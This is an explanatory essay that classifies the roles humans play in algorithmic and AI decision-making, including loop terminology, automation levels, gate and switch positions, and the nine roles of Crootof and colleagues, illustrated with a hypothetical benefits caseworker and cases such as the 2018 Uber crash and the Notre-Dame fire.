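# What Humans Are For in AI Decisions: Classifications of the Human Role

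## What it means to put a human in an automated decision

Public agencies, companies and armed forces use software to help decide who receives a benefit, which patient needs treatment and what a weapon may strike. Laws and internal rules often require a person to take part in such decisions. This person is usually called a "human in the loop". In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price cite researcher Ben Green's collection of more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. They also observe that the law seldom states why the human is there or what the human should do. Researchers in law, engineering and philosophy have tried to fill this gap by classifying the human role. Some classifications sort people by their place in the process and others by what they contribute to it.

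In a hypothetical benefits agency, software compares the income that claimants declare with the payroll records that employers file. If the two differ by more than a set amount, the software flags a suspected overpayment and drafts a letter demanding the money back. A caseworker then opens the flag and either dismisses it or signs it to send the letter, which cannot go out without her signature.

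The caseworker is a reviewer, a person an organisation places in the process to check, approve, explain or answer for its decisions. The claimant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The decision system includes the software, the caseworker, her colleagues and the procedures that connect them, because together they produce the letter.

### Software that advises and software that decides

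Formally, the agency's software only advises. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) distinguishes decision-support systems, which recommend and leave the final choice to a person, from systems that make the decision themselves. But it also warns against treating a decision as human merely because a person signs off at the end. By the time a recommendation reaches the caseworker, the software has selected the relevant data and drawn inferences from them. If she accepts the result mainly because a machine produced it (a tendency psychologists call automation bias), the process is in effect automated. Some scholars call this arrangement "quasi-automation".

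The briefing's example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary, in England, began using in 2017 to sort people into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. Frequent agreement is weak evidence of deference by itself, because careful officers would also often agree with an accurate tool. Cases in which the tool is wrong provide better evidence. Still, the EDPS seems right to take the cautious view that where people rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding and arrange its oversight accordingly. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) notes that the EU's Court of Justice has also broadened what counts as an automated decision, by holding that merely producing a credit score can be one.

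The agency's software also makes some decisions alone. It passes over every claimant whose records agree closely enough, and nobody opens those files. The caseworker can catch a false flag, but she will never see an overpayment the software missed or a claimant the agency has underpaid. Crootof and colleagues report a similar worry about European data-protection law, that a rule based only on the last step leaves out the automated steps before it.

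### Where the loop comes from

The word "loop" comes from control engineering. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on. The room warms, and the thermostat measures again. This is a loop because the effect of each action becomes the next input. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes a control loop as a system that keeps adjusting its actions in response to their effects so as to reach or hold a desired state. Engineers call such a system closed-loop. An open-loop device, such as a toaster on a timer, runs without checking the result.

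Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, traces the first mathematical models of a human operator inside a control system to work on tanks and aircraft in the 1940s, by Tustin in Britain and by James, Nichols and Phillips in the United States. These engineers treated the operator as a component of the loop and described the operator with the same kinds of equations they used for the machine. A pilot who sees the aircraft drift, moves the stick and watches the drift shrink is part of the loop in the full engineering sense.

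Computers then took over much of this continuous correction, and people began supervising the computers. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, describes what engineers meant by supervisory control. In the strict sense, a computer closes the control loop through its own sensors and actuators, while one or more people set the starting conditions, receive information and make adjustments from time to time. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the outcome. The report's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger approaching and presses "door open" to reverse the automatic closing. A broader sense also covers computers that only process data for display, or that turn a command into detailed actions without immediate feedback.

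In aviation research, being "out of the loop" was a performance problem. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, found one of the earliest uses of the phrase in a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, which described leaving the controller out while a computer directed the planes. Experiments in the following years found that pilots outside the manual control loop noticed changes in the behaviour of the controls more slowly than pilots flying by hand, and recovered less well.

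It is doubtful that the caseworker stands in a loop of this sort. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that decision systems lack the return path that makes a loop a loop. Information arrives from many places, a decision goes out, and nobody expects the result to flow back to each source. In their view the engineering sense has blurred into the everyday one, in which a colleague keeps someone "in the loop" by passing on news. They allow a real loop only in interactive machine learning, where human feedback improves the model, and they add that such loops do not exist to provide oversight. (They also charge that the phrase gives the public false comfort.)

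This is correct for a single letter, because the caseworker signs, the claimant receives a demand, and nothing comes back to the software. The argument is weaker over several months. A manager who tracks how many flags the caseworkers dismiss, and raises the threshold when the number climbs, has closed a loop in the ordinary engineering sense. *Keeping an Eye on AI* models oversight this way, with people monitoring the system, assessing risks against their goals, and then deciding whether to intervene.

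### Aviation, weapons and machine learning

The phrase has since spread to fields that give the human different roles. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) identifies three lineages. In aviation, the human must prevent unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, the human must authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, the human's interactions train the model.

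Even within aerospace, usage varies. In *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (2024), Barshi, a NASA researcher writing for air traffic controllers, describes a person as in the loop when directly controlling the machine, on the loop when supervising automation and ready to step in, and out of the loop when lacking control or even feedback. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) defines a human as in the loop if the system takes no action without that person's approval. Someone who approves a computer's planned trajectory but touches no controls is in the loop under the second definition but hardly under the first. In research on driving, Merat and colleagues found that some authors call drivers out of the loop once their hands leave the wheel. Others reserve the phrase for drivers who have stopped paying attention.

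The weapons debate centers on approval, because the presence or absence of a human bears directly on whether a use of force is lawful. Machine-learning researchers often mean something that involves no approval. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) gives the examples of workers who label training data and people who help improve a spam filter by marking emails as spam. Baum and Laux complain that computer scientists use the same term for an annotator who labels examples and a manager who could override a hiring recommendation, though only the manager can affect the decision about a particular applicant.

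The caseworker fits the weapons sense well, since her signature authorises the letter. She fits Barshi's sense poorly, because she neither operates the matching software nor watches over a process that would run on without her. Whether she is in the loop in the machine-learning sense depends on whether the agency uses her dismissals to retrain the software, which she may not know. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users of AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) may have to do all three jobs at once.

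### A definition and its authors' doubts about it

Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as an individual involved in "a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm". The definition covers a doctor who chooses whether to consult a diagnostic tool, a lawyer who changes the settings of a document search halfway through, and a commander who declines to engage a recommended target. It also covers people who oversee a process and can intervene in an individual decision, whom other writers would place "on" the loop. It does not cover a company whose software rejects job applicants without any human review, because humans there are "off" the loop.

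The definition does not require the human to do the job well, or even to be able to do it. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, use a narrower definition to separate real involvement from the mere appearance of it. They count a human as in the loop only if that person has some meaningful influence over particular cases, such as the power to grant or deny a benefit. Suppose the agency gives its caseworker forty seconds per flag and reprimands her for dismissing flags. Under the narrower definition she is probably not in the loop, though she appears to be to the claimant who reads her name on the letter. Crootof and her co-authors would say that she is in the loop but failing at the job. Their broader definition is better for a study of roles, because laws regularly put people in positions where they cannot succeed, and a definition that left those people out would hide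 the failure.

The definition focuses on a single decision, and Crootof and colleagues themselves call it "inherently misleading" for that reason. Humans also design the software, select its data, set its thresholds, buy it, order others to use it and investigate when it goes wrong. For a self-driving lorry, Crootof and colleagues list the engineers who set its tolerance for risk, the insurers who judge it safer than a driver, the employers who require its use, the inspectors who study crashes and the officials who lay out the streets. Jones, whose work on the law of automation they draw on, holds that humans will always be in the loop because automation always operates in a social setting.

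Whether anyone counts as in the loop also depends on how one describes the task. A lift without an operator has no human in the loop if its task is to travel to the requested floor, but it does if the task includes choosing the floor, because passengers make that choice.

At the benefits agency, the software's designer and the manager who bought it may matter more than the caseworker. Suppose the designer decided that the software should spread yearly earnings evenly over twelve months. It would then flag a fruit picker who earned everything in one summer, and truthfully declared nothing in the winter, for hiding income. The caseworker may dismiss the flag if she spots the pattern, but the software will flag the next fruit picker too. The designer could prevent these flags by changing the calculation, and the manager could do so by refusing to pay for the software until it was changed. A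 regulator who looks only for the human in the loop will find the caseworker, and perhaps retrain her, but will miss the designer and the manager.

### Position, function and reason

The phrase "human in the loop" conflates three questions about the caseworker: where she stands in the process (her position), what she contributes to the decision (her function), and why the decision needs that contribution (the reason for it).

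Her position follows from the agency's procedure. She is what Baum and Laux call a gate, a human whose contribution is required for any decision to be made, whereas a switch is a human who can stop or change a decision that would otherwise go through. Baum and Laux add that anyone whose sign-off is mandatory is a gate, however routine the signing has become. A caseworker who studies each file for twenty minutes holds the same position as one who clicks "approve" without reading.

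So the position doesn't determine what she does. She might ring the employer and drop the flags that rest on a clerical mistake, or notice that a sudden jump in income was back pay, which the matching rule does not account for. She might write the paragraph that tells the claimant how the debt arose. Or she might do none of this, and serve only as the named person the claimant can complain about. Crootof and her co-authors distinguish nine roles of this kind.

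The function does not determine the position either. If the agency changes its procedure so that every letter goes out after five working days unless the caseworker stops it, she changes from a gate to a switch. Her work may still be reading files and looking for errors, but the change affects how well she can do it, because when there is a backlog, letters now go out unread instead of waiting for her.

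Officials who agree on everything else about the human's role can still disagree about the reason for it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues note that the debate over keeping humans involved has mostly been about whether they make decisions safer or more accurate, and whether they serve other values such as legitimacy and dignity. Two officials might both want the caseworker to check the figures behind each flag, one because the matching software makes too many mistakes, and the other in the belief that nobody should face a demand for money that no human has considered. If engineers improved the software until its flags were almost never wrong, the first official could move the caseworker to other work, but the second would still need a human to consider each case.

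The agency also cannot determine which function to assign from the reason alone. To spare claimants false debts, the caseworker could check every flag before the letter goes out, or hear complaints afterwards and cancel mistaken debts. Some of the work may not need a reviewer, because a better rule for seasonal earnings would remove the fruit pickers' flags before anyone had to sign them.

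## Where the human stands in the decision process

People usually describe a reviewer's position as in, on or out of the loop. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI products, treats these as levels of autonomy and puts a fourth, human control, before them. It also asks developers to explain what their chosen level means in practice and why it suits the application. This is sensible because usage still varies. The catalogue counts a person who only confirms the machine's work as in the loop, while *Beyond Levels of Automation*, like Barshi, uses the phrase only for direct control.

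### Ten levels of automation

An older scale lists what the computer does instead of using the metaphor. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled vehicles that search underwater and recover objects with mechanical arms. An operator could guide an arm directly or hand part of the job to a computer, and their scale describes ten ways of dividing the work. The table paraphrases the version in the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard.

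| Level | What the computer does | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Gives the human limited time to veto, then acts | The computer acts |
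| 7 | Acts, then tells the human | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the human only if asked | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the human only if it judges this necessary | The computer acts |
| 10 | Acts alone | The computer acts |

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can have a different level of automation at each stage, which a single number for the whole system would hide. The benefits agency's software is highly automated at the first two stages because it collects and compares payroll records without anyone's approval, but it needs the caseworker's signature before it sends a letter.

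For tasks with more uncertainty and risk, the FAA advises designers to go no higher than level 4, where the system suggests a preferred option but the human still has to carry out the action. At level 5, the human only has to approve the action.

Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), objects that putting human control and computer autonomy at opposite ends of one scale makes it seem that more of one must mean less of the other. He proposes two separate dimensions, so that designers can aim for high automation and high human control together. Software that gathered all of a claimant's records automatically, and let the caseworker change any assumption it made about them, would have both. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the scale is useful for prediction. They agree with another researcher, Kaber, that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex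 systems, and that their predictions often don't match what happens there. It is therefore safer to use the levels to describe how a system divides the work than to predict how well people will do it.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux object instead that the scale treats the step from level 5 to level 6 like any other. At level 5 the computer waits for approval, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes in time. They hold that this changes the human's causal role in kind, from permitting the action to stopping it.

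They define both roles in terms of a decision process *P* and a human *H*. *H* is a gate if *P* cannot produce an effective decision without *H*'s contribution. *H* is a switch if two conditions hold. First, *P* produces a decision on every default path, meaning every path it follows when nobody outside the process intervenes. Second, on at least one path, *H* intervenes and prevents, changes or overrides the decision, or the process itself. The right-hand column of the table gives a rough test, which is whether the decision goes through when *H* does nothing. It does if *H* is a switch, but not if *H* is a gate.

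A switch who intervenes becomes necessary for that particular result and can look like a gate in that moment, but a gate is necessary for every decision. A switch can also intervene by acting on a person in the process rather than on the software, as when a team leader notices that a tired caseworker is signing without reading and takes her off the queue.

A person whose sign-off is mandatory is a gate, but whether a sign-off is mandatory is not always clear. Suppose a fault causes the agency's software to post a letter that nobody has signed. If an unsigned demand has no legal force, the caseworker is still the gate for the demand, though not for posting the letter. If the agency collects money on unsigned letters anyway, she was never a gate, even if the manual requires her signature. The word "effective" in the definition covers both cases, because the test is whether the decision takes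 effect without her.

A human who watches without intervening is harder to classify. Suppose two supervisors can each stop the letters. One reads them all, finds nothing wrong and lets them go, while the other is asleep. The same letters go out either way, so neither supervisor has made a causal difference to any of them. Baum and Laux accept this, but they deny that the attentive supervisor is idle, because she vouches for the letters and would have stopped a bad one. Their definition of a switch does not distinguish the two supervisors, since both have the power to intervene, so they need a further definition, of the human overseer.

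The definitions also leave a gap when applied to a whole system. Suppose the software sends letters about small debts by itself and holds those about large debts for the caseworker. She is neither a gate for the whole process, because the small-debt letters go out without her, nor a switch, because the large-debt letters do not go out by default. Treating the two kinds of letter as two processes solves this. Baum and Laux say that the classification depends on how one marks off the process, so they have already accepted this drawback.

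### When a switch can act

Baum and Laux distinguish three timings for human involvement. In the synchronous case, the human can intervene before a decision takes effect. The intervention need not be fast, so a clerk who checks a batch of letters overnight, before the morning post, is synchronous. In the asynchronous case, the human reviews decisions afterwards and can change only later ones, for example by adjusting the software's settings or having it retrained. In the anticipatory case, the human sets limits in advance on what the system may do. This differs from ordinary design because the system is already in service, the human has a particular use in mind, and the limits can still be revised.

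A manager who reads last month's results and sets next month's threshold seems to be doing asynchronous and anticipatory work in the same meeting. Baum and Laux would call the work asynchronous when the manager asks whether past decisions were acceptable, and anticipatory when the question is whether the range of permitted decisions is narrow enough. The distinction matters most where software acts too fast or too often for anyone to review its decisions one by one.

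*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes an asynchronous case in a university statistics course. For three months, eight tutors reviewed conversations between a teaching chatbot and 159 students, each giving feedback on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before using it, and updated the chatbot with it only once. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not see whether their corrections mattered. A redesigned interface helped them choose which conversations to review and share their work with one another, but they remained unsure whether the corrections had any effect. A study of eight tutors on one course cannot show how common this problem is, but it does show that an asynchronous switch depends on someone else to apply the correction to the system, and that the person in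 the role may not know whether this has happened.

One driver can hold several positions in the same car, which the phrase "a human in the loop" does not distinguish. In an example from Baum and Laux, the car cannot set a destination or change lanes without the driver's input or confirmation, so the driver is a gate for both. The car reroutes around traffic unless the driver overrides it, so the driver is a synchronous switch for routing. Emergency braking happens too quickly for anyone to intervene, but if the driver can adjust how readily the brakes respond, perhaps within a range the law allows, the driver is an anticipatory switch for braking.

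### Overseeing a process one is part of

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone with systematic preparation who is in a position to consciously monitor a process and intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. The attentive supervisor may meet this definition, unlike the sleeping one. Baum and Laux admit that "substantially" is hard to pin down, because there is no agreed measure of what is safe enough.

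They then claim that oversight is always a switch role, because an overseer watches a process from outside and can intervene without taking part in each decision. A person in a gate role is part of the process, so having to click "approve" on every case does not make someone an overseer.

This is right about someone who routinely clicks through approvals, but less obvious for a careful gate. A trained caseworker who reads every file and refuses to sign the bad ones is prepared, monitors the software and reduces its risks, so she meets nearly all of the definition. Baum and Laux would reply that she holds two roles, and that she oversees the process only to the extent that she stands back from it. That is consistent, but it follows from their decision to treat oversight as external, and someone who counts a refusal to sign as an intervention could fairly call her both an overseer and a gate.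 Either way, a signature on every file does not prove that there was oversight. Baum and Laux apply this point to EU law, which often treats a human's presence in the process as oversight.

Holding both roles is a problem because the caseworker's signature is part of the process she is supposed to judge. If her manager counts signed letters, finding fault with the software makes her own figures worse. After approving hundreds of flags, she may also trust the next one too readily. But she knows the files better than an outsider would.

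Baum and Laux offer two remedies for cases where nobody else is available. An organisation can spread oversight over layers, so that the caseworker handles single files, someone independent looks for patterns across many decisions, and someone else checks compliance with the rules. It can also design the work to expose disagreement, for instance by showing the caseworker where her decisions depart from an independent benchmark. Baum and Laux don't expect either remedy to remove the conflict altogether. The layered approach looks more robust, since it doesn't rely on the caseworker to notice her own bias.

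### Thinking beside the machine or through it

Two people in the same causal position can reach their judgements in different ways. Baum and Laux call the arrangement complementary if the human could in principle have reached the same judgement by independent means, and hybrid if the judgement depends on the machine's own representations. Among gates, a judge who weighs a reoffending score alongside the case file is complementary, while a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality display is hybrid. Among switches, an operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on camera is complementary, while an intensive-care clinician is hybrid if years of using a warning system have taught her to judge danger in the system's terms.

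The clinician's case is troubling because an overseer needs some independence from the system, and she keeps its framing even when she overrides it. But the judge may also be less independent than the label "complementary" suggests. Baum and Laux cite experiments by Green and Chen in which algorithmic risk scores changed people's decisions, sometimes for the worse. A judge who could have decided without the score may still have decided differently because of it, so "complementary" means only that an independent check was possible.

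### How much the human's answer can change

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify human involvement using oracle machines, a concept from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can calculate. An oracle machine is a program that can pause and ask an outside source, the oracle, a question it cannot answer itself. In this model, the software and its procedures are the program, and the human is the oracle. The human doesn't have to be right or even consistent, but the developer must be unable to know the answers beforehand.

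Only "real queries" count, meaning questions to which different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. The power to halt the program does not count. Whether a query is real can depend on the rest of the conversation. Suppose a program has to guess the sum of two whole numbers. Learning that the first number is even rules out no possible sums. Learning next that the second is even shows that the sum is even, but only because of the earlier answer.

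Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three arrangements and illustrate each with a route planner:

- **Total function.** The program produces an output for every input by itself, and the human can only accept it or stop it. The planner shows the driver one route to take or ignore. They call this trivial monitoring.
- **Many-one reduction.** The program does its work, asks one real question and returns the answer as the output. The planner offers several routes, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and the driver picks one. This is endpoint action.
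- **Turing reduction.** The program can ask any number of real questions, and earlier answers can determine later ones. The driver says she wants to visit her sibling, and the planner asks when she is travelling and what she needs to bring. It might end by recommending a train, or a day closer to the sibling's birthday. This is involved interaction.

Asking more questions does not always make an arrangement more powerful. A planner that asks a fixed list of twenty yes-or-no questions could in theory offer a single choice from 2^20 (over a million) options instead. The two are almost equivalent mathematically, but only the twenty questions are practical for a driver. Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because each question also reveals something about what the program is doing, though they concede that long exchanges make responsibility harder to assign.

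Someone who signs off on a finished output, and can only approve or block it, is a gate for Baum and Laux but a trivial monitor for Chiodo and colleagues, who place this person with those "on the loop". The disagreement comes from whether stopping counts as an outcome. If the caseworker's dismissal only means that no letter goes out, she is a trivial monitor. If it closes the case in the claimant's favour, the process has two possible outputs and she chooses between them, which is endpoint action. From the claimant's side, the second description is surely better.

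The schemes also measure different things. Baum and Laux ask what happens if the human stays silent, while Chiodo and colleagues ask how far the human's answer can shape the result. Chiodo and colleagues treat input the machine requests as computationally equivalent to input the human volunteers, so their scheme does not distinguish approval from veto. They also apply their scheme somewhat inconsistently. They argue that a bank that accepts every applicant above a cut-off score has slipped from endpoint action into trivial monitoring. Yet by their definition a question is real if different answers could lead to different results, and the bank could still answer differently, so its change in behaviour leaves the structure of the process the same.

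### Where these arrangements fail

Chiodo and colleagues sort failures into five classes: the machine's components, the process and workflow, the interface between human and machine, the human, and outside circumstances such as bad laws. The classes came from one author's ethics consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022, where developers often dismissed problems as "human error" and so not their responsibility. The team then compared the classes with the research literature. This supports a checklist, but not an estimate of how often each failure occurs. Chiodo and colleagues expect trivial monitoring to suffer most from fatigue and misplaced trust, endpoint action from poor interfaces, and involved interaction from complexity.

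In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but spent 4.1 of those seconds misclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It warned the human driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking down for about six seconds, after 19 minutes in which she had not needed to do anything. Chiodo and colleagues find all five classes of failure in the case, including a workflow that relied on constant readiness from someone with nothing to do. The driver was formally a switch throughout, but the warning came too late for her to be an effective one.

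When Notre-Dame caught fire in April 2019, a person acted as the gate. As is standard in France, the alarm did not call the fire brigade, so someone had to. The detection system sent the monitoring office a message that read "fire", without an exact location. The employee on duty, who was working alone on his third day, sent a guard to check, but the guard climbed to the wrong attic. The employee then rang his manager, who did not answer. More than thirty minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the brigade. Chiodo and colleagues treat this as a failure of endpoint action, with causes that range from the vague message to the rule against automatic calls. The case also shows that a gate can add risk when delay is dangerous. In such cases, it would be safer to move from level 5 to level 6, with an alarm that calls the brigade unless someone cancels it within a few minutes.

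### Users of AI agents

AI agents have prompted new scales. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role of the user. They imagine the same agent, with the same tools, receiving the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Only the user's part changes:

- As an **operator**, the user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises pages.
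- As a **collaborator**, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over its part at any time.
- As a **consultant**, the user gives preferences and advice while the agent leads. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no means of taking over.
- As an **approver**, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for a consequential step.
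- As an **observer**, the user can read the activity logs and, in an emergency, shut the agent down.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, because a developer can require even a very capable agent to ask before every step. The example supports their argument, but their proposed test for autonomy fits it less well. Evaluators would first run the agent without help, then add human involvement until it succeeds. A weak agent built to run alone would fail the first round and get a lower autonomy level only because it needed help.

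*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has adopted Feng and colleagues' five roles to sort agents by risk. Scales differ, however, in whether they describe the human's role or the AI's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the five roles with an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, in which the AI is the "consultant" and contributes only when a human calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user, and the agent is in charge.

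Even an attentive approver can refuse only the steps that the agent refers to them, just as the caseworker can correct only the files that the software flags. Users can specify some of these steps in advance. For the rest, the agent has to recognise which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult to do reliably. They also worry about users who approve without paying attention.

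### The same position, different work

Suppose a bank's software drafts loan refusals, and each one needs two signatures before it goes out. A credit analyst looks for mistakes, such as a regular salary that the software took for a one-off transfer. A compliance officer signs so that the regulator has a named person to question. Both are gates at level 5, and either could judge the case without the software.

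The analyst needs the applicant's bank statements and enough time to read them. The officer needs a record of who approved what, and the authority to demand changes when the regulator objects. The bank would be measuring the wrong thing if it judged the analyst by how well she answered the regulator, or the officer by how many misread salaries he caught.

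## The nine roles and other lists of what humans contribute

The bank's credit analyst and its compliance officer hold the same position but do different work. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles, and in their terms the analyst has a corrective role and the officer has an accountability role. They do not sort the roles by who benefits, so the last column of the table is inferred from their descriptions.

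| Role | What the human is there to do | Example | Who mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adjust for unusual cases or counter bias | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that wrongly assumes the patient will accept a blood transfusion | Decision subject |
| Resilience | Take over, or shut the system down, when it fails | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot sends the plane into a dive | Public |
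| Justificatory | Give reasons, so that the decision is or appears legitimate | An official tells a prisoner why the board refused parole | Decision subject, or the organisation if the reasons are only for show |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the decision subject | A judge passes sentence even though an algorithm might predict reoffending better | Decision subject |
| Accountability | Be liable, blameworthy or answerable | A doctor has the final say over a program's recommendation and takes responsibility for it | Decision subject and public, or the organisation if the human takes blame that belongs elsewhere |
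| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risks of automation | A company adds a reviewer in order to tick a box on a compliance form | Organisation |
| Friction | Slow the system down, or slow its adoption | A trader has to approve each high-speed trade | Public |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | A driver stays in the cab of an automated lorry | Reviewer |
| Interface | Connect people with the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details into specialist software and explains the result | Decision subject, and the organisation, which saves the cost of a friendlier program |

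A claimant who hears only that there is "a human in the loop" cannot tell whether that person is there to serve her, to serve the agency or to preserve a human job.

### How the list was made

Legal scholars had mostly studied human involvement one field at a time, for example in autonomous weapons under the law of war or automated benefits under administrative law. Crootof and colleagues, whose expertise runs from armed conflict to health and privacy law, compared the fields. Many of their roles draw on arguments that others had already made. The friction role is based partly on Ohm and Frankle's work on deliberately inefficient technology, and the warm body role on Pasquale's argument that robots should complement professionals rather than replace them.

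Some of the labels are older too. Kaminski, one of the three authors, had already divided concerns about algorithmic decisions into dignitary, justificatory and instrumental ones in *Binary Governance* (2019). The first two labels reappear in the list of nine. Instrumental concerns, which are about consequences such as error and bias, correspond roughly to the corrective role.

This method produces a varied list of roles, but it can't show how common each one is. Crootof and colleagues "suspect" that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins, but they offer no count. They also disagree about how far to trust algorithms. In a joking footnote, Crootof calls Price's outlook "techno-utopian" and Price calls hers that of a "progress-hating monster". They take no joint position on which decisions machines should make, which may be why they don't rank the roles.

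They call the list illustrative rather than exhaustive, and say that one person often fills several roles at once. They include distasteful reasons for keeping a human alongside admirable ones, because policymakers may act on either. They also note that a regulator may want a human in the loop regardless of performance, or even to make performance worse. For example, a rule that a person must approve every high-speed trade would slow trading down because people are slow. Someone who judged the rule by how quickly trades went through would wrongly conclude that it had failed. This seems the most valuable point in the list, since most discussions of oversight assume that the human is there to make the decisions better.

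The list confuses reasons for including a human with functions the human performs. Crootof and her co-authors introduce it as nine possible reasons and then describe nine roles. Fixing errors, taking over, explaining and slowing the process down are functions, but dignity is a value to protect, and saving jobs is a motive for keeping the post. An agency that gives its caseworker "the dignitary role" has told her why she is there, but not what to do when she opens a file. Crootof and her co-authors come close to saying this when they describe a weaker version of the dignitary argument, in which a human protects dignity by filling other roles on the list, for example by considering the claimant's circumstances.

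### The caseworker in all nine roles

Every role on the list could apply to the caseworker at the benefits agency, although all she visibly does is sign or dismiss.

A caseworker who reviews the software's debt flags has a corrective role when she drops one because the "extra income" was back pay. She has a resilience role if she notices that the payroll feed has delivered every employer's file twice, doubling everyone's earnings, and has the letters stopped. Her role is justificatory when she explains in writing how a debt arose, and she may also protect the claimant's dignity if she listens to them before the agency demands money. Her name on the letter makes her accountable, which is fair if she had the records and enough time to read them. She is the interface when a claimant rings because the online form makes no sense.

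The caseworker also causes friction, because she can read perhaps thirty files a day, while the software could send ten thousand letters overnight. She is a stand-in if a minister answers criticism of the software by telling parliament that a human reviews every case. She is a warm body if her union won a promise that no caseworker would lose a job to automation.

She would fill the stand-in and warm body roles even if she signed every letter without reading it, because they do not depend on anything she does at her desk. A consultant who watched her work for a week could describe how she corrects and explains, but would have to ask the minister or the union about her other roles.

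The list is most helpful when the agency wants to change something. Suppose it plans to send the letters automatically and have the caseworker check one in twenty afterwards. She could still spot a repeated mistake, such as the fruit pickers' flags, but most one-off errors would reach the claimants. The friction would disappear. Responsibility would probably move to the manager who approved the new procedure. The minister could still tell parliament that there was human oversight, which would be true in a sense. An agency that considered only accuracy would miss most of these effects.

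### Society as a party to the loop

Six years before the list of nine, the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan named two major functions for humans in *Society-in-the-Loop*. The first is to identify and correct misbehaviour. For example, a credit-scoring system might reject an adult as too young because someone mistyped the applicant's age, and a human might notice the mistake from the applicant's photograph. The second is to provide someone who will bear the consequences when the system causes harm, who could be the operator of a drone or the programmers of a self-driving car.

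The functions correspond to the corrective and accountability roles, except that Rahwan also expects a person who stands to suffer for mistakes to have an incentive to minimise them. This is plausible for the programmers, who can change the software, but much less so for a driver who gets control of the car a second before a crash and has no means of preventing it.

Neither function covers giving reasons or respecting the person affected. If the benefits software never made a mistake and the agency's director were answerable for every letter, neither function would require a caseworker. A claimant would still have reason to complain if no one explained why she owed money or listened to her.

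Rahwan's larger proposal is about goals. Everyone agrees that a pilot supervising an autopilot should land the plane safely, but an algorithm that controls millions of cars, or filters the news for millions of readers, affects people who want different things. He argues that society then has to settle how to trade values such as security and privacy against each other, and who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens. If driverless cars make roads safer, for example, someone has to decide how to divide the gain between passengers and pedestrians. He calls this arrangement "society in the loop" and describes it as a human in the loop plus a social contract, the political philosophers' term for the agreement that makes a government's authority legitimate.

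He suggests several ways to put it into practice. Researchers can survey the public, as he and his colleagues did by collecting more than 30 million decisions about dilemmas for driverless cars. Professional auditors can send invented job applications to a hiring algorithm to see whether it discriminates, and other programs can monitor an algorithm while it is in use. He takes seriously the journalist Walter Lippmann's warning that ordinary people cannot be informed about every question of policy. He answers that experts can tell the public the facts but cannot dictate what it should value.

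At the benefits agency, someone has to decide how many false demands are acceptable for each million recovered. The caseworker cannot find the answer in her files, and the software's designer probably should not choose it. This is a question for society in Rahwan's sense, but society is not a tenth role. Rahwan says that its involvement is slower and more like public comment on legislation than the review of individual decisions. Society would help set the standard that the caseworker applies when she corrects the software.

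### Who the reviewer works for

Scholars have said that human oversight of AI and automated decision-making (ADM) improves performance, preserves human agency and locates responsibility. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (2026), Goldenfein reads the evidence as showing that oversight does none of these well, and asks why lawmakers still rely on it. Goldenfein's answer is partly that managers can use oversight to balance legal compliance, efficiency and liability.

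The proposal distinguishes three legal forms. The law can require a human as a final decision-maker, a system operator or a supply-chain input. These forms differ in how the overseer relates to the organisation that controls the automation, and therefore in how much the overseer can do and who is accountable for the result.

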